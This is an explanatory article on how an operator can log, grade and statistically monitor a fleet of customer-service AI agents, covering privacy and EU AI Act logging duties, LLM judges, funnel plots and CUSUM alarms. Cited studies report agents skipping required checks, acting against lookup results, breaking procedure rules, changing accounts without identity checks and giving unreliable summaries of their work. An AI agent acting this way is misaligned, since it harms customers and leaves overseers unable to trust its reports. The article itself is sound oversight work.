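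Privacy limits what an operator can record more than disk space does. Traces contain names, addresses and order histories, and customers volunteer more than the agent needs, such as surgery that explains why a coat no longer fits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An operator can remove card numbers and replace names with codes before storing a trace, but it has to choose carefully what to remove, because a filter that deletes every date would also delete the delivery date needed to check a refund.

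Most engineers can work from the short records. The operator can restrict the full text to a few people and log each time one of them opens it. These limits can slow an investigation, as Anthropic's privacy controls did in 2025 when it was looking for faults in its own service. It helps to decide in advance who can approve wider access in an emergency and how quickly they must respond.

### Logging duties in law

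The EU's AI Act also imposes logging duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention document versions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise.

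Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that providers must also keep the logs under their control. Under the Act, a provider can be any company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds an agent on a rented model could therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer if its agent were high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in safety-regulated products under Annex I. The duties will cover most systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

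An agent that answers questions and pays refunds appears to fall outside the high-risk class. *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm) lists biometrics, employment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the areas Annex III covers. It also reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, systems used only for customer service do not count as credit assessment. An agent that judges whether a customer can afford to pay by instalments might well count.

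Voice agents need closer checking because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give as a high-risk example a call-centre system that infers customers' emotions from tone, pitch and volume. This applies even if the system only decides when to transfer an angry caller to a person. A system that detects a raised voice but draws no conclusion about emotion does not count. The definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, so an agent that judges a customer's mood only from typed words seems to fall outside it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission was taking comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

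Some industries have their own rules. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) was the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's report warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when.

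These are suggestions, but brokerages also have binding duties to preserve records of business communications, whether or not they use AI. A brokerage would need to check whether those duties cover its agent's conversations with customers before deleting their full text after 30 days.

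## Deciding whether a contact was handled wrongly

Even complete records do not give an operator an error rate. The record of the shoe refund shows that agent 17 paid €85, but somebody has to compare the payment with the policy in force on 12 May to see that the customer should have received €80. Until the retailer grades its contacts in this way, it cannot know that agent 17's error rate has risen from 2% to 6%.

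Ordinary software, an employee or a language model (called a judge) can grade a contact. Customers' later behaviour also provides evidence. The table lists evidence about a single contact roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it misses | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the final order or account with policy | False statements, and refusals that leave the order unchanged | Within minutes |
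| Fixed rules on tool calls | Errors that involve no tool call, and breaches spread over several calls | Before or just after the call |
| Reversals, repeat contacts and complaints | Errors that customers don't notice or are happy with | Days to months later |
| Human review | Most contacts, because staff have time for only a few | Days to weeks later |
| A judge | Errors that leave no sign in the trace, and others that the model misreads | Minutes to hours later |

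### Checking the result against policy

Software can check a refund by reading the price and the delivery and return dates from the order system, calculating the amount due under the current policy, and comparing it with the amount the agent paid. For the shoes, it would find a €5 difference the same morning. Such a check finds errors that cause no technical fault, which can be the majority. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested an inexpensive agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final state was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

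A benchmark's designers supply the correct final state for every task. In live service, the operator has this only for test contacts, which are scripted requests with a known right answer. To check any other contact, the operator has to write its policy as code, which is easy for return periods and hard for "reasonable wear". The code also needs its own copy of the current policy. If it used the document that agent 17 had loaded, it would also calculate €85 and approve the payment.

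The trace may not contain all the facts needed to judge a contact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied actions that a user requests and that look appropriate but break policy because of company data the agent never sees. At the retailer, that data could include a refund block that the fraud team recorded in a separate system. Five models committed such violations in 90–98% of the risky test cases. The paper's own checker classified about 93% of the traces correctly, with five false positives and 37 missed violations.

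A check of the final state would miss two of agent 17's three errors. When the agent tells the woman with the dress that she has 14 days, nothing in her order changes. The man's order shows an unreturned coat, as it would if he had never asked for a refund. The trace can help with the man's case, because software can list the contacts in which an agent looked up the refund policy and an order but paid nothing, and then calculate whether each refund was due.

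### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule tests a tool call against a condition written in code, such as "no refund may include the delivery charge". It can block the call before it runs or grade it afterwards. *Reason Less, Verify More* used rules that checked the database before allowing a change, and GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The paper calls this result suggestive because nobody has replicated it. The rules made little difference on the retail tasks, where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

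Rules can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into such rules, replayed its rules over recorded runs of agents that had worked without them. One rule, which required the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have refused five of the six booking calls in successful airline runs. An early version of another would have refused 95.9% of the payment requests in successful telecom runs. Some of these refusals may be correct, because a run can pass its test despite containing a forbidden call. An operator can still replay a new rule over last month's contacts to check, with little effort, whether it would flag nearly all of them.

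A rule that checks one call at a time can miss a breach that builds up over several. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. For example, if agent 17 may refund up to €100 per order without approval, two refunds of €60 on one order would each pass a rule that checks only the amount of each refund. Other procedures don't change a record. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of telecom troubleshooting, where an agent has to diagnose the problem, instruct the customer and verify the result in that order.

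### Skipped checks with a right result

Suppose the man with the coat says it arrived 20 days ago, and an agent with the current policy refunds him without looking up the delivery date. If he is right, the order ends up as the policy requires. But the same shortcut produces a serious error if the next customer says 20 days when it has been 40.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents skip a required check but still reach the right result. They ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. For each tool call that changed a record, their software ran a coded version of the policy to see which facts the decision depended on, then searched the earlier tool calls for one that had supplied those facts. They found near-misses in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed a record. Most often, agents moved a customer to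 a new flight without confirming that it was open for booking.

The measurement depends heavily on the search code, which a language model wrote. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand for comparison. Code by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly, but only 35% to 41% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were right. The method also cannot show that an agent acted on what it looked up. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents following long policy documents, agents frequently ran a required check and then acted against its result.

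The operator should count these near misses separately from serious errors, because the contacts ended correctly. The operator should also choose carefully which skipped steps to count. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found in *Willful Disobedience* that 48 of 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved perfect results broke at least one rule of procedure. The model's most common breach by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In seven instances, o4-mini made account changes without the required identity check, which matters much more to an operator.

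### Signals that arrive later

A reversal, in which an employee undoes what the agent did, is good evidence of an error because somebody has examined the case. But a mistaken refund won't be reversed if nobody reviews it. Repeat contacts are weaker evidence, since a customer may come back about a different order, and a customer whose problem wasn't solved may give up. An operator that counts repeat contacts within seven days must also wait seven days for the figure. Complaints can take longer, and a customer may dispute a card payment months later.

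All three signals would mostly miss agent 17's refunds of the delivery charge. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that existing monitoring did not reveal them. This is one independent researcher's small sample, and it can include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so the percentage does not estimate how often failures go unnoticed.

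### Why the usual service measures can look healthy

Many operators already track customer satisfaction and the share of contacts closed without a person. Neither depends on whether the answer was correct.

Suppose a tenth of agent 17's customers answer a survey, giving 50 scores a day with an average of 4.2 out of 5. Of the 20 customers a day whom the outdated policy affects, about two will answer. If the customer who was refused a refund gives a 1 and the customer who unexpectedly received €5 gives a 5, the average falls to 4.15. This fall of 0.05 is smaller than ordinary daily variation, since if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the daily average has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

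A fault can even improve the share of contacts closed without a person, because a wrong refusal also closes the contact. If an edit deletes the instruction to send injury complaints to staff, the agent will close those contacts itself, and the share will rise.

### Human review and sampling

A trained employee can judge things that are hard to check with code, such as whether a reply was misleading. The employee needs to see the conversation, the tool calls and the current policy. Without the current policy, an employee who remembers last year's rule would think agent 17's polite explanation of a 14-day limit was correct.

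Companies that sell automated call scoring often say that human quality teams traditionally review 1% to 3% of calls. They benefit from a low figure, but arithmetic gives a similar one. An employee who takes 50 contacts a day handles about 1,000 a month, so a supervisor who reviews five to ten of them sees 0.5% to 1%. At 1%, the retailer would review 200 contacts a day, or five per agent. Even if agent 17 makes serious errors in 6% of its contacts, the five reviewed would include none on nearly three days out of four.

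Reviewers can find more errors by choosing contacts that are likely to contain them, such as large refunds or contacts that led to complaints. The error rate in such a targeted sample is not the agent's error rate. Suppose that 2,000 of the retailer's 20,000 daily contacts involve a refund, with serious errors in 11% of them, and that the other 18,000 have errors in 1%. Reviewers grade 200 at random from each group and find 22 errors and 2 errors. That is 24 errors in 400 contacts, or 6%, which would make a healthy fleet look like agent 17. Weighting each group by its share of all contacts gives the correct figure:

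(0.1 × 11%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 2%

This weighting works because the reviewers chose at random within each group and the operator knows the size of both groups. Weighting cannot correct a sample of only complaints, because such a sample contains no information about customers who did not complain.

### How well judges grade agents

A judge can grade every contact, but it is harder to tell whether the grades are right. Sharma and colleagues' judge cost about $0.019 per trace. At that rate, the retailer could grade all 20,000 daily contacts for about $380.

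Judges do well when they are given specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a human on about 96% of 941 itemised decisions about one model's work, almost as often as it agreed with itself on a second run. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes on what a correct run had to achieve, and took a majority vote over several runs of the judge. Agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.92, but the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

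Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It matters here because errors are rare. At the retailer, a judge that approved every contact would catch no errors but would still agree with a perfect human grader 98% of the time. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a rule-based check decided whether agents' answers had support in the trace, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%, so two graders choosing independently at those rates would agree on 75.4%. Kappa is therefore (77.6 − 75.4) / (100 − 75.4), or about 0.09.

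Results are worse for open-ended grading and hard cases. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), two people scored 48 samples and were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of them, but the judge came within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six judges grade tool calls in 3,808 artificial business tasks. On hard requests without a reference answer, the judges' average match with the correct scores was between 77% and 82% for most of the agents they graded. This measure gives partial credit, so these are not percentages of correct verdicts. Large and small judges did about equally well. Combining all six was no better than using the best one, which suggests that they tend to miss the same things.

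Itemised scoring instructions raised the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but for another combination the advantage disappeared on hard requests. Providing a correct reference answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's match by 3.9 points on average, apparently because the model marked down sequences of calls that differed from the reference but worked just as well.

Sharma and colleagues tested the situation closest to the retailer's, using simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Their judge checked conversations against rules that a model had extracted from the agent's instructions, but it did not see the correct results. At one reasonable threshold, it flagged only 48% of the failed runs, partly because a wrong database entry often leaves no sign in the conversation. The judge was GPT-5 mini and the agents were older models, so current models may do better.

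These studies suggest giving a judge the tool results, the final state of the order and the current policy, and asking it about each kind of error separately. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for this evidence, since *HANDBOOK.md* found it to be the least reliable part of the record. The operator still has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on the operator's own contacts.

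### Correcting a judge's error rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The catch rate is the share of serious errors that it flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of good contacts that it flags. Suppose they are 80% and 5%. On a normal day agent 17 makes 10 serious errors in 500 contacts. The judge catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 24.5 of the 490 good contacts, so the observed error rate is 32.5 in 500, or 6.5%. After the agent loads the old policy, it makes 30 serious errors in 500 contacts. The judge catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 23.5 of the 470 good contacts, so the observed rate is 9.5%, which is less than half again as high as before, although serious errors have tripled.

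The correction follows from writing the observed rate as the sum of the two kinds of flag:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting the false-flag rate from both sides leaves

observed rate − false-flag rate = true rate × (catch rate − false-flag rate)

and dividing gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

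For the retailer, (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) is 2%, and (9.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) is 6%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model is the judge, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. The formula stays valid when the mix of good and bad contacts changes, because it uses the judge's accuracy on each kind separately.

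The correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate when errors are rare. If the true false-flag rate is 6% but the operator believes it is 5%, a true error rate of 2% is estimated as 3.3%. The division also magnifies random variation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a weak judge's catch rate is close to its false-flag rate.

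Comparing agents is easier than measuring any one of them, because an error in the estimated false-flag rate shifts every agent's estimate by the same amount. But this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every agent's contacts. If agent 17 serves customers in a language that the judge reads badly, and the false-flag rate there is 8%, the agent's normal 2% error rate will appear as 9.4%, almost exactly what the outdated policy would produce. The operator therefore needs human grades from each language and type of queue, and new ones over time because the judge's accuracy may change.

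### Using a few human grades to correct many

To measure the judge's accuracy, people grade a random sample of contacts without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they grade 400. At a 2% error rate, only about eight will contain serious errors, so the catch rate will be very uncertain. Uncertainty in the false-flag rate adds more error to the corrected estimate, because that rate applies to the other 392. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, a fleet error rate estimated from 20,000 judge grades and corrected this way would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 400 human grades alone would give a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

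The formula becomes useful when the operator can reuse a larger sample of human grades. If the judge's accuracy has stayed the same, using 4,000 grades collected over several weeks reduces the standard error for a single day's fleet rate to about 0.5 points.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the human grades and uses the judge for a small adjustment:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all contacts − judge's rate in sample)

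Suppose people find nine errors in the 400 contacts, or 2.25%. The judge flags 7% of the same contacts but 6.5% of the whole fleet's, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad contacts and the estimate should come down. The operator multiplies the 0.5-point difference by a weight, λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the 2.25%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. For this judge it is about 0.25, which gives an estimate of about 2.1%. Setting λ to 0 would ignore the judge, while setting it to 1 would again make the result worse than human grades alone, because this judge makes many false flags.

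At the best weight, 400 human grades and 20,000 judge grades are together about as informative as 490 human grades. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good contacts instead of 5%, the same number of grades would be as informative as nearly 780 human grades. When errors are rare, reducing false flags can therefore help an operator more than grading more contacts with the same judge.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this method into an alarm. At each step, the monitor receives a few correctly labeled cases and a larger batch labeled by a second model. It updates its estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began and calculates a lower bound on that average. The alarm goes off when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a tolerance chosen in advance.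 The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is, but an inaccurate model makes the alarm slower.

In the main language-model test, a small model answered questions from public benchmarks, which the researchers made harder from step 200. Each step supplied one question with a correct label and 15 without. The true average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a version that used only the correct labels. The alarm came sooner with better labelling models, at about step 450 for GPT-4.1.

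The saving of 30 steps is modest, and the test used benchmark questions with definite answers, which are easier to grade than refund conversations. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which may be too high for an operator that has to investigate each one. Averaging over the whole period can also hide a recent decline in an agent that has worked well for a long time. After 100 days at 2% and ten at 6%, agent 17's average would still be only 2.4%.

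## Finding the agent whose error rate has risen

Grading gives the retailer an error rate for each of its 40 agents, but those rates will differ even when no agent is malfunctioning. To judge whether an agent's rate is unusually high, the retailer can compare it with the other agents' rates or with the agent's own past rates. The second comparison usually finds a new fault sooner, but it requires a record of the agent's past rates.

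### Comparing agents with each other

Suppose reviewers grade 100 contacts from each agent. If every agent has a true error rate of 2%, about five of the 40 will show no errors, and about two will show five or more. One of those two would rank last, and an engineer might spend a day looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

A funnel plot shows how much difference chance alone would produce. Each agent is a point, with the number of graded contacts on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the expected rate, p, and curves above and below it mark the limits of ordinary variation. The limits usually lie two and three standard deviations from the line. For n graded contacts,

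standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At an expected error rate of 2%, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points for an agent with 100 graded contacts and 0.7 points for one with 400. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the expected rate, is therefore 6.2% for the first agent and 4.1% for the second. The limits narrow as the number of contacts grows, which gives the funnel plot its name.

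The statistician David Spiegelhalter developed the funnel plot to compare hospitals and surgeons. His letter *Funnel plots for institutional comparison* responded to colleagues who wanted to replace hospital "league tables" with control charts, which factories use to spot unusual batches. According to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, funnel plots became the National Health Service's standard method for comparing clinical outcomes. In 2013 they contributed to a decision to restart children's heart surgery at Leeds General Infirmary.

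The formula assumes that chance variation is symmetrical, which is inaccurate when errors are rare. Under this assumption, a healthy agent should exceed the three-deviation limit about 0.13% of the time. With 100 contacts, however, an agent exceeds the 6.2% limit if it makes seven or more errors, and the exact binomial probability of that is 0.4% for a healthy agent. The retailer can instead set the limit as a number of errors and calculate the exact probability of reaching it.

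If the retailer flags any agent with six or more errors in 100 graded contacts, it will flag a healthy agent about 1.5% of the time. With 40 agents, that makes about 0.6 false flags per round of grading. Agent 17, whose true error rate is 6%, will reach six errors only 56% of the time, so the retailer could easily miss it. If the retailer instead grades all 500 of each agent's daily contacts and flags those with 20 or more errors, it will wrongly flag a healthy agent about 0.3% of the time and catch agent 17 about 98% of the time, provided the grades are correct.

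### Allowing for harder queues

Some agents make more errors because their customers ask for harder things. In the earlier sampling example, serious errors occurred in 11% of contacts that involved a refund and in 1% of the others. An agent with refunds in 10% of its contacts would therefore have an expected error rate of 2%. If the retailer moved that agent to a returns queue where 40% of contacts involved refunds, its expected rate would rise to 5%:

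(0.4 × 11%) + (0.6 × 1%) = 5%

Six errors in 100 contacts would be three times the expected number in the old queue but only 1.2 times that in the new one. Hospitals call this adjusting for case mix, and they plot the ratio of observed to expected deaths instead of the raw death rate. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, the guide to a free software package for making such plots, gives the example of a hospital whose death rate is higher because it treats more elderly patients.

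Poor adjustment can lead to false accusations. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered over 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and a public inquiry later considered whether statistics could have exposed him sooner. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) reports that statistics could have done so. But in a pilot investigation with only basic adjustment, many innocent doctors also appeared to have high death rates, for reasons such as caring for elderly patients in nursing homes.

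The operator also has to avoid adjusting an agent's expected error rate for anything the fault causes. For example, if a broken tool makes customers write back and the operator treats repeat contacts as harder work, it will expect more errors from the faulty agent, which will hide the fault.

Even after adjustment, the error rates of healthy agents will probably differ by more than chance predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. This matters most when the operator has graded many contacts. Suppose the true rates of healthy agents have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around 2%. With 15,000 graded contacts per agent in a month, the ordinary upper limit is 2.3%, so the plot would flag a healthy agent whose rate has always been 2.5%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend adding the variance between units to the variance from sampling, which raises this limit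 to about 3.5%. They estimate the variance between units after moving the most extreme results closer to the rest, so that a faulty unit doesn't widen the limits used to detect it.

Separating types of contact can also make a fault much easier to see. Agent 17 normally makes 5.5 errors in about 50 refund contacts a day. If all 20 errors that the outdated policy adds are in refund contacts, its error rate for refunds rises from 11% to 51%. Grading ten refund contacts and flagging the agent at five errors would catch the fault 65% of the time, compared with 56% for 100 contacts chosen at random, and would wrongly flag a healthy agent only about 0.25% of the time. However, the operator has to guess which types to separate, and each extra group adds another 40 chances of a false flag.

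### False flags across many agents

Flagging every agent that makes six or more errors in 100 contacts produces, on average, 0.6 false flags and 0.56 true ones in a round where only agent 17 is faulty. About half the flags are therefore wrong, although each healthy agent has only a 1.5% chance of being flagged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found a similar problem at HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals. HealthGrades gave its lowest rating to hospitals that fell below a central 90% range. Chance alone would put about 5% of hospitals there, and 10% to 15% received the rating. Spiegelhalter and colleagues concluded that between a third and a half of the hospitals rated as unusually good or bad did not deserve that rating.

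The strictest remedy limits the chance of even one false flag in a round. To keep that chance below 5% across 40 agents, each agent's chance must be below 0.125%, which here means raising the threshold to eight errors. But an agent with a 6% error rate reaches eight errors only 25% of the time.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. For each agent, the operator calculates a p-value, the probability that a healthy agent would do at least as badly by chance. The operator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 10%/40, the second with 2 × 10%/40, and so on. It then flags the agent with the last p-value that is below its limit, and every agent ranked before it. On average, no more than 10% of the flags should then be false. In the retailer's case, an agent that stands out alone still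 needs eight errors to be flagged, but if two agents each have seven, the method flags both.

This method's threshold changes with each round's results, which is hard to explain to the people it affects. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that a 10% limit usually led to a p-value threshold of about 0.001 in their hospital data, so the English regulator used a fixed threshold of 0.001.

The retailer could also keep the low threshold but grade another 400 contacts from each flagged agent, and investigate only if 16 or more contain serious errors. Fewer than one in a hundred healthy agents would fail this second check, while an agent that makes serious errors in 6% of contacts would fail it about 97% of the time. This adds little grading because a typical round flags at most two agents.

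### Comparing an agent with its own past

Graders who check 200 contacts a day, five per agent, need 20 days to reach 100 per agent. If agent 17's fault starts on day 15, most of its 100 graded contacts will predate the fault. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, likewise object to funnel plots for surgeons because combining results over time can delay the discovery of a change. They recommend a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which updates after every case.

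A CUSUM weighs two explanations of an agent's results, here that its error rate is still 2% and that it has risen to 6%. A serious error is three times as likely under the second explanation (0.06/0.02). A good contact is slightly less likely (0.94/0.98, or about 0.96). If the contacts are independent, the evidence from a series of them is the product of these ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

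- for a serious error, add ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10
- for a good contact, add ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042
- if the score falls below zero, reset it to zero
- if the score reaches h, raise an alarm

One error therefore raises the score by about as much as 26 good contacts lower it. At a 2% error rate, errors come about 50 contacts apart, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 6%, they come about 17 contacts apart, so the score climbs.

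The reset to zero prevents a good record from delaying the detection of a new fault. Without it, 100 healthy days would lower agent 17's score to about −940. After the error rate rose to 6%, it would take 70 days for the score to return to zero.

E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted it to surgery, where patients' risk of death varies. The retailer can likewise weight each contact by its expected error rate, so that an agent gets more credit for handling a difficult request correctly. If the chart tests whether the odds of an error have tripled, an error on a refund with an expected error rate of 11% adds 0.90 to the running total, and a good result subtracts 0.20. For a contact with an expected rate of 1%, an error adds 1.08 and a good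 result subtracts 0.02.

These weights matter when the mix of requests changes, for example when customers return unwanted presents in January. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients considerably affected false alarms even on adjusted charts. The retailer would therefore have to recheck its threshold after moving work between queues.

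### Setting the alarm and calculating the delay

The threshold h determines how often false alarms occur. While an agent is healthy, the average of the two ratios is exactly 1 (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959), so the product has no tendency to grow. The chance that a product starting at 1 ever reaches some large number M is then at most 1/M. A run of bad luck can begin at any contact, so false alarms should come, on average, at least M graded contacts apart. The operator can therefore choose M and set

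h = ln(graded contacts wanted between false alarms across the fleet)

Suppose the retailer grades every contact and will accept one false alarm in 100 days from all 40 charts together. The retailer grades 2 million contacts in that time, so h is ln(2,000,000), or 14.5. After agent 17's fault begins, its score rises by an average of 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or about 0.027, per contact. Dividing 14.5 by the unrounded average gives a detection delay of about 540 contacts. The table compares this delay with those for other ways of grading.

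| Grading | h | Average gain per graded contact | Graded contacts until alarm | Days | Extra serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact, without mistakes | 14.5 | 0.027 | 540 | 1.1 | 22 |
| 2% of contacts, without mistakes | 10.6 | 0.027 | 400 | 40 | 790 |
| Every contact, by a judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good contacts | 14.5 | 0.0065 | 2,200 | 4.4 | 89 |
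| Every contact, by a judge that catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 14.5 | 0.015 | 980 | 2.0 | 39 |

The judge charts count flags instead of confirmed errors. The 5% judge flags 6.5% of agent 17's contacts before the fault and 9.5% after it, so the weights become ln(0.095/0.065), or 0.38, for a flag and ln(0.905/0.935), or −0.033, for no flag. Each verdict carries much less information than a correct grade, but the judge grades 50 times as many contacts, so it finds the fault in about a ninth of the time that perfect grading of a 2% sample needs.

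Which contacts the graders check can matter even more. A 2% sample gives the retailer 400 graded contacts a day. If all 400 were refund contacts, a chart that tests for a rise in the error rate from 11% to 30% would find agent 17 in under three days, with about 54 extra errors. Spreading the 400 grades over all contacts takes 40 days. However, the refund chart would not show a fault that affected only address changes, so the retailer should keep part of the sample random.

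These delays are approximate averages. The formula ignores two effects that nearly cancel. The last error carries the score slightly past h, which lengthens the delay, and the reset to zero shortens it. Chance matters more, and the average of 540 contacts could easily be 300 or 800 in a particular case. The times also assume that grades arrive immediately, but human reviewers may be days behind.

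The rule for h is conservative because a healthy agent's score is usually at or near zero. In the retailer's case, false alarms would probably be dozens of times rarer than planned. By simulating healthy contacts, the retailer could probably lower h to about 10 and find agent 17 in under 400 contacts. However, the calculation is valid only if healthy contacts fail independently. If a brief outage in the order system causes a cluster of errors, several agents' scores may jump together.

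Doubling the interval between false alarms adds ln 2, or 0.69, to h, which delays the discovery of agent 17 by only 26 contacts.

### When the new error rate is a bad guess

The retailer based the weights on an error rate of 6%, but it can't know in advance how bad a fault will be. The same chart would also catch a more serious fault, signaling after about 80 contacts if an agent's error rate rose to 20%. It is slow to detect smaller faults, because the score tends to rise only when the error rate is above about 3.7%. If agent 17's error rate went from 2% to 3%, its score would still tend to fall and would reach the threshold only through a chance run of errors, probably after several months.

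*Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that reuse earlier reasoning, notes that most analyses of CUSUMs with a wrongly guessed rate assume the score still tends upward after the change. An operator relying on those analyses could overlook cases where it doesn't. A second chart with weights for 3% would find the smaller rise in about 6,500 contacts, or 13 days. Running both charts on every agent requires a slightly higher h to keep the same total number of false alarms.

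The baseline rate can be wrong as well. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases of a resistant infection in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year. The following three years brought 40, 41 and 38 cases, and the trust missed its target each time, largely because the baseline year happened to have unusually few cases. A healthy agent has a 13% chance of making no serious errors in 100 contacts, so a baseline from 100 graded contacts could be just as misleading. Using a longer baseline period helps, and so does moving each agent's estimated rate part of the way towards the fleet average.

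The operator must also decide when to update the baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations that fixed baselines set off alarms when agents change for legitimate reasons, while moving baselines can miss a slow decline. One option is for the retailer to update the baseline only after a deliberate change, such as a new model version, and after people have checked the agent's work.

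### What to do with an alarm

An alarm means only that a healthy agent would be unlikely to produce those results. England's hospital regulator has used CUSUMs to monitor about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts, a potential total of nearly 200,000 charts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the regulator received 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. Its staff first checked whether the hospital's data recording or mix of patients could explain each alert, and they took 42 up with the hospitals.

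They also describe how Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which set off alerts on two surveillance systems from mid-2007, repeatedly and wrongly blamed the coding of its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 concluded that death rates had been too high for a sustained period, particularly among emergency admissions. A retailer may likewise find it convenient to blame alarms on the judge or on a difficult week. Grading a fresh sample of the agent's contacts by hand would test that explanation within a day or two.

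### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

A simpler monitor would test every day whether each agent's error rate was significantly above 2%, using the usual 5% significance level. That level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for a single test planned in advance. With 40 healthy agents, the retailer would get about two false alarms a day. If the daily results were independent, about 64% of the healthy agents would set off at least one false alarm over 20 days.

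Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far has the same flaw. As contacts accumulate, the difference between the observed and expected error rates fluctuates above and below zero by chance. With each test, the difference may cross the threshold for investigation, and an operator that investigates at the first crossing is acting on the most extreme result so far.

An e-process remains valid however often the operator checks it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is healthy. The bettor starts with €1, and each graded contact multiplies the money by an amount that depends on the result. The bets must have no expected profit if the agent is healthy. The two CUSUM ratios meet this condition because tripling the money after an error and losing about 4% of it after a good contact breaks even on average at a 2% error rate. The chance that the money ever reaches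 €20 if the agent is healthy is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. Reaching €20 at any check is therefore good evidence against the claim.

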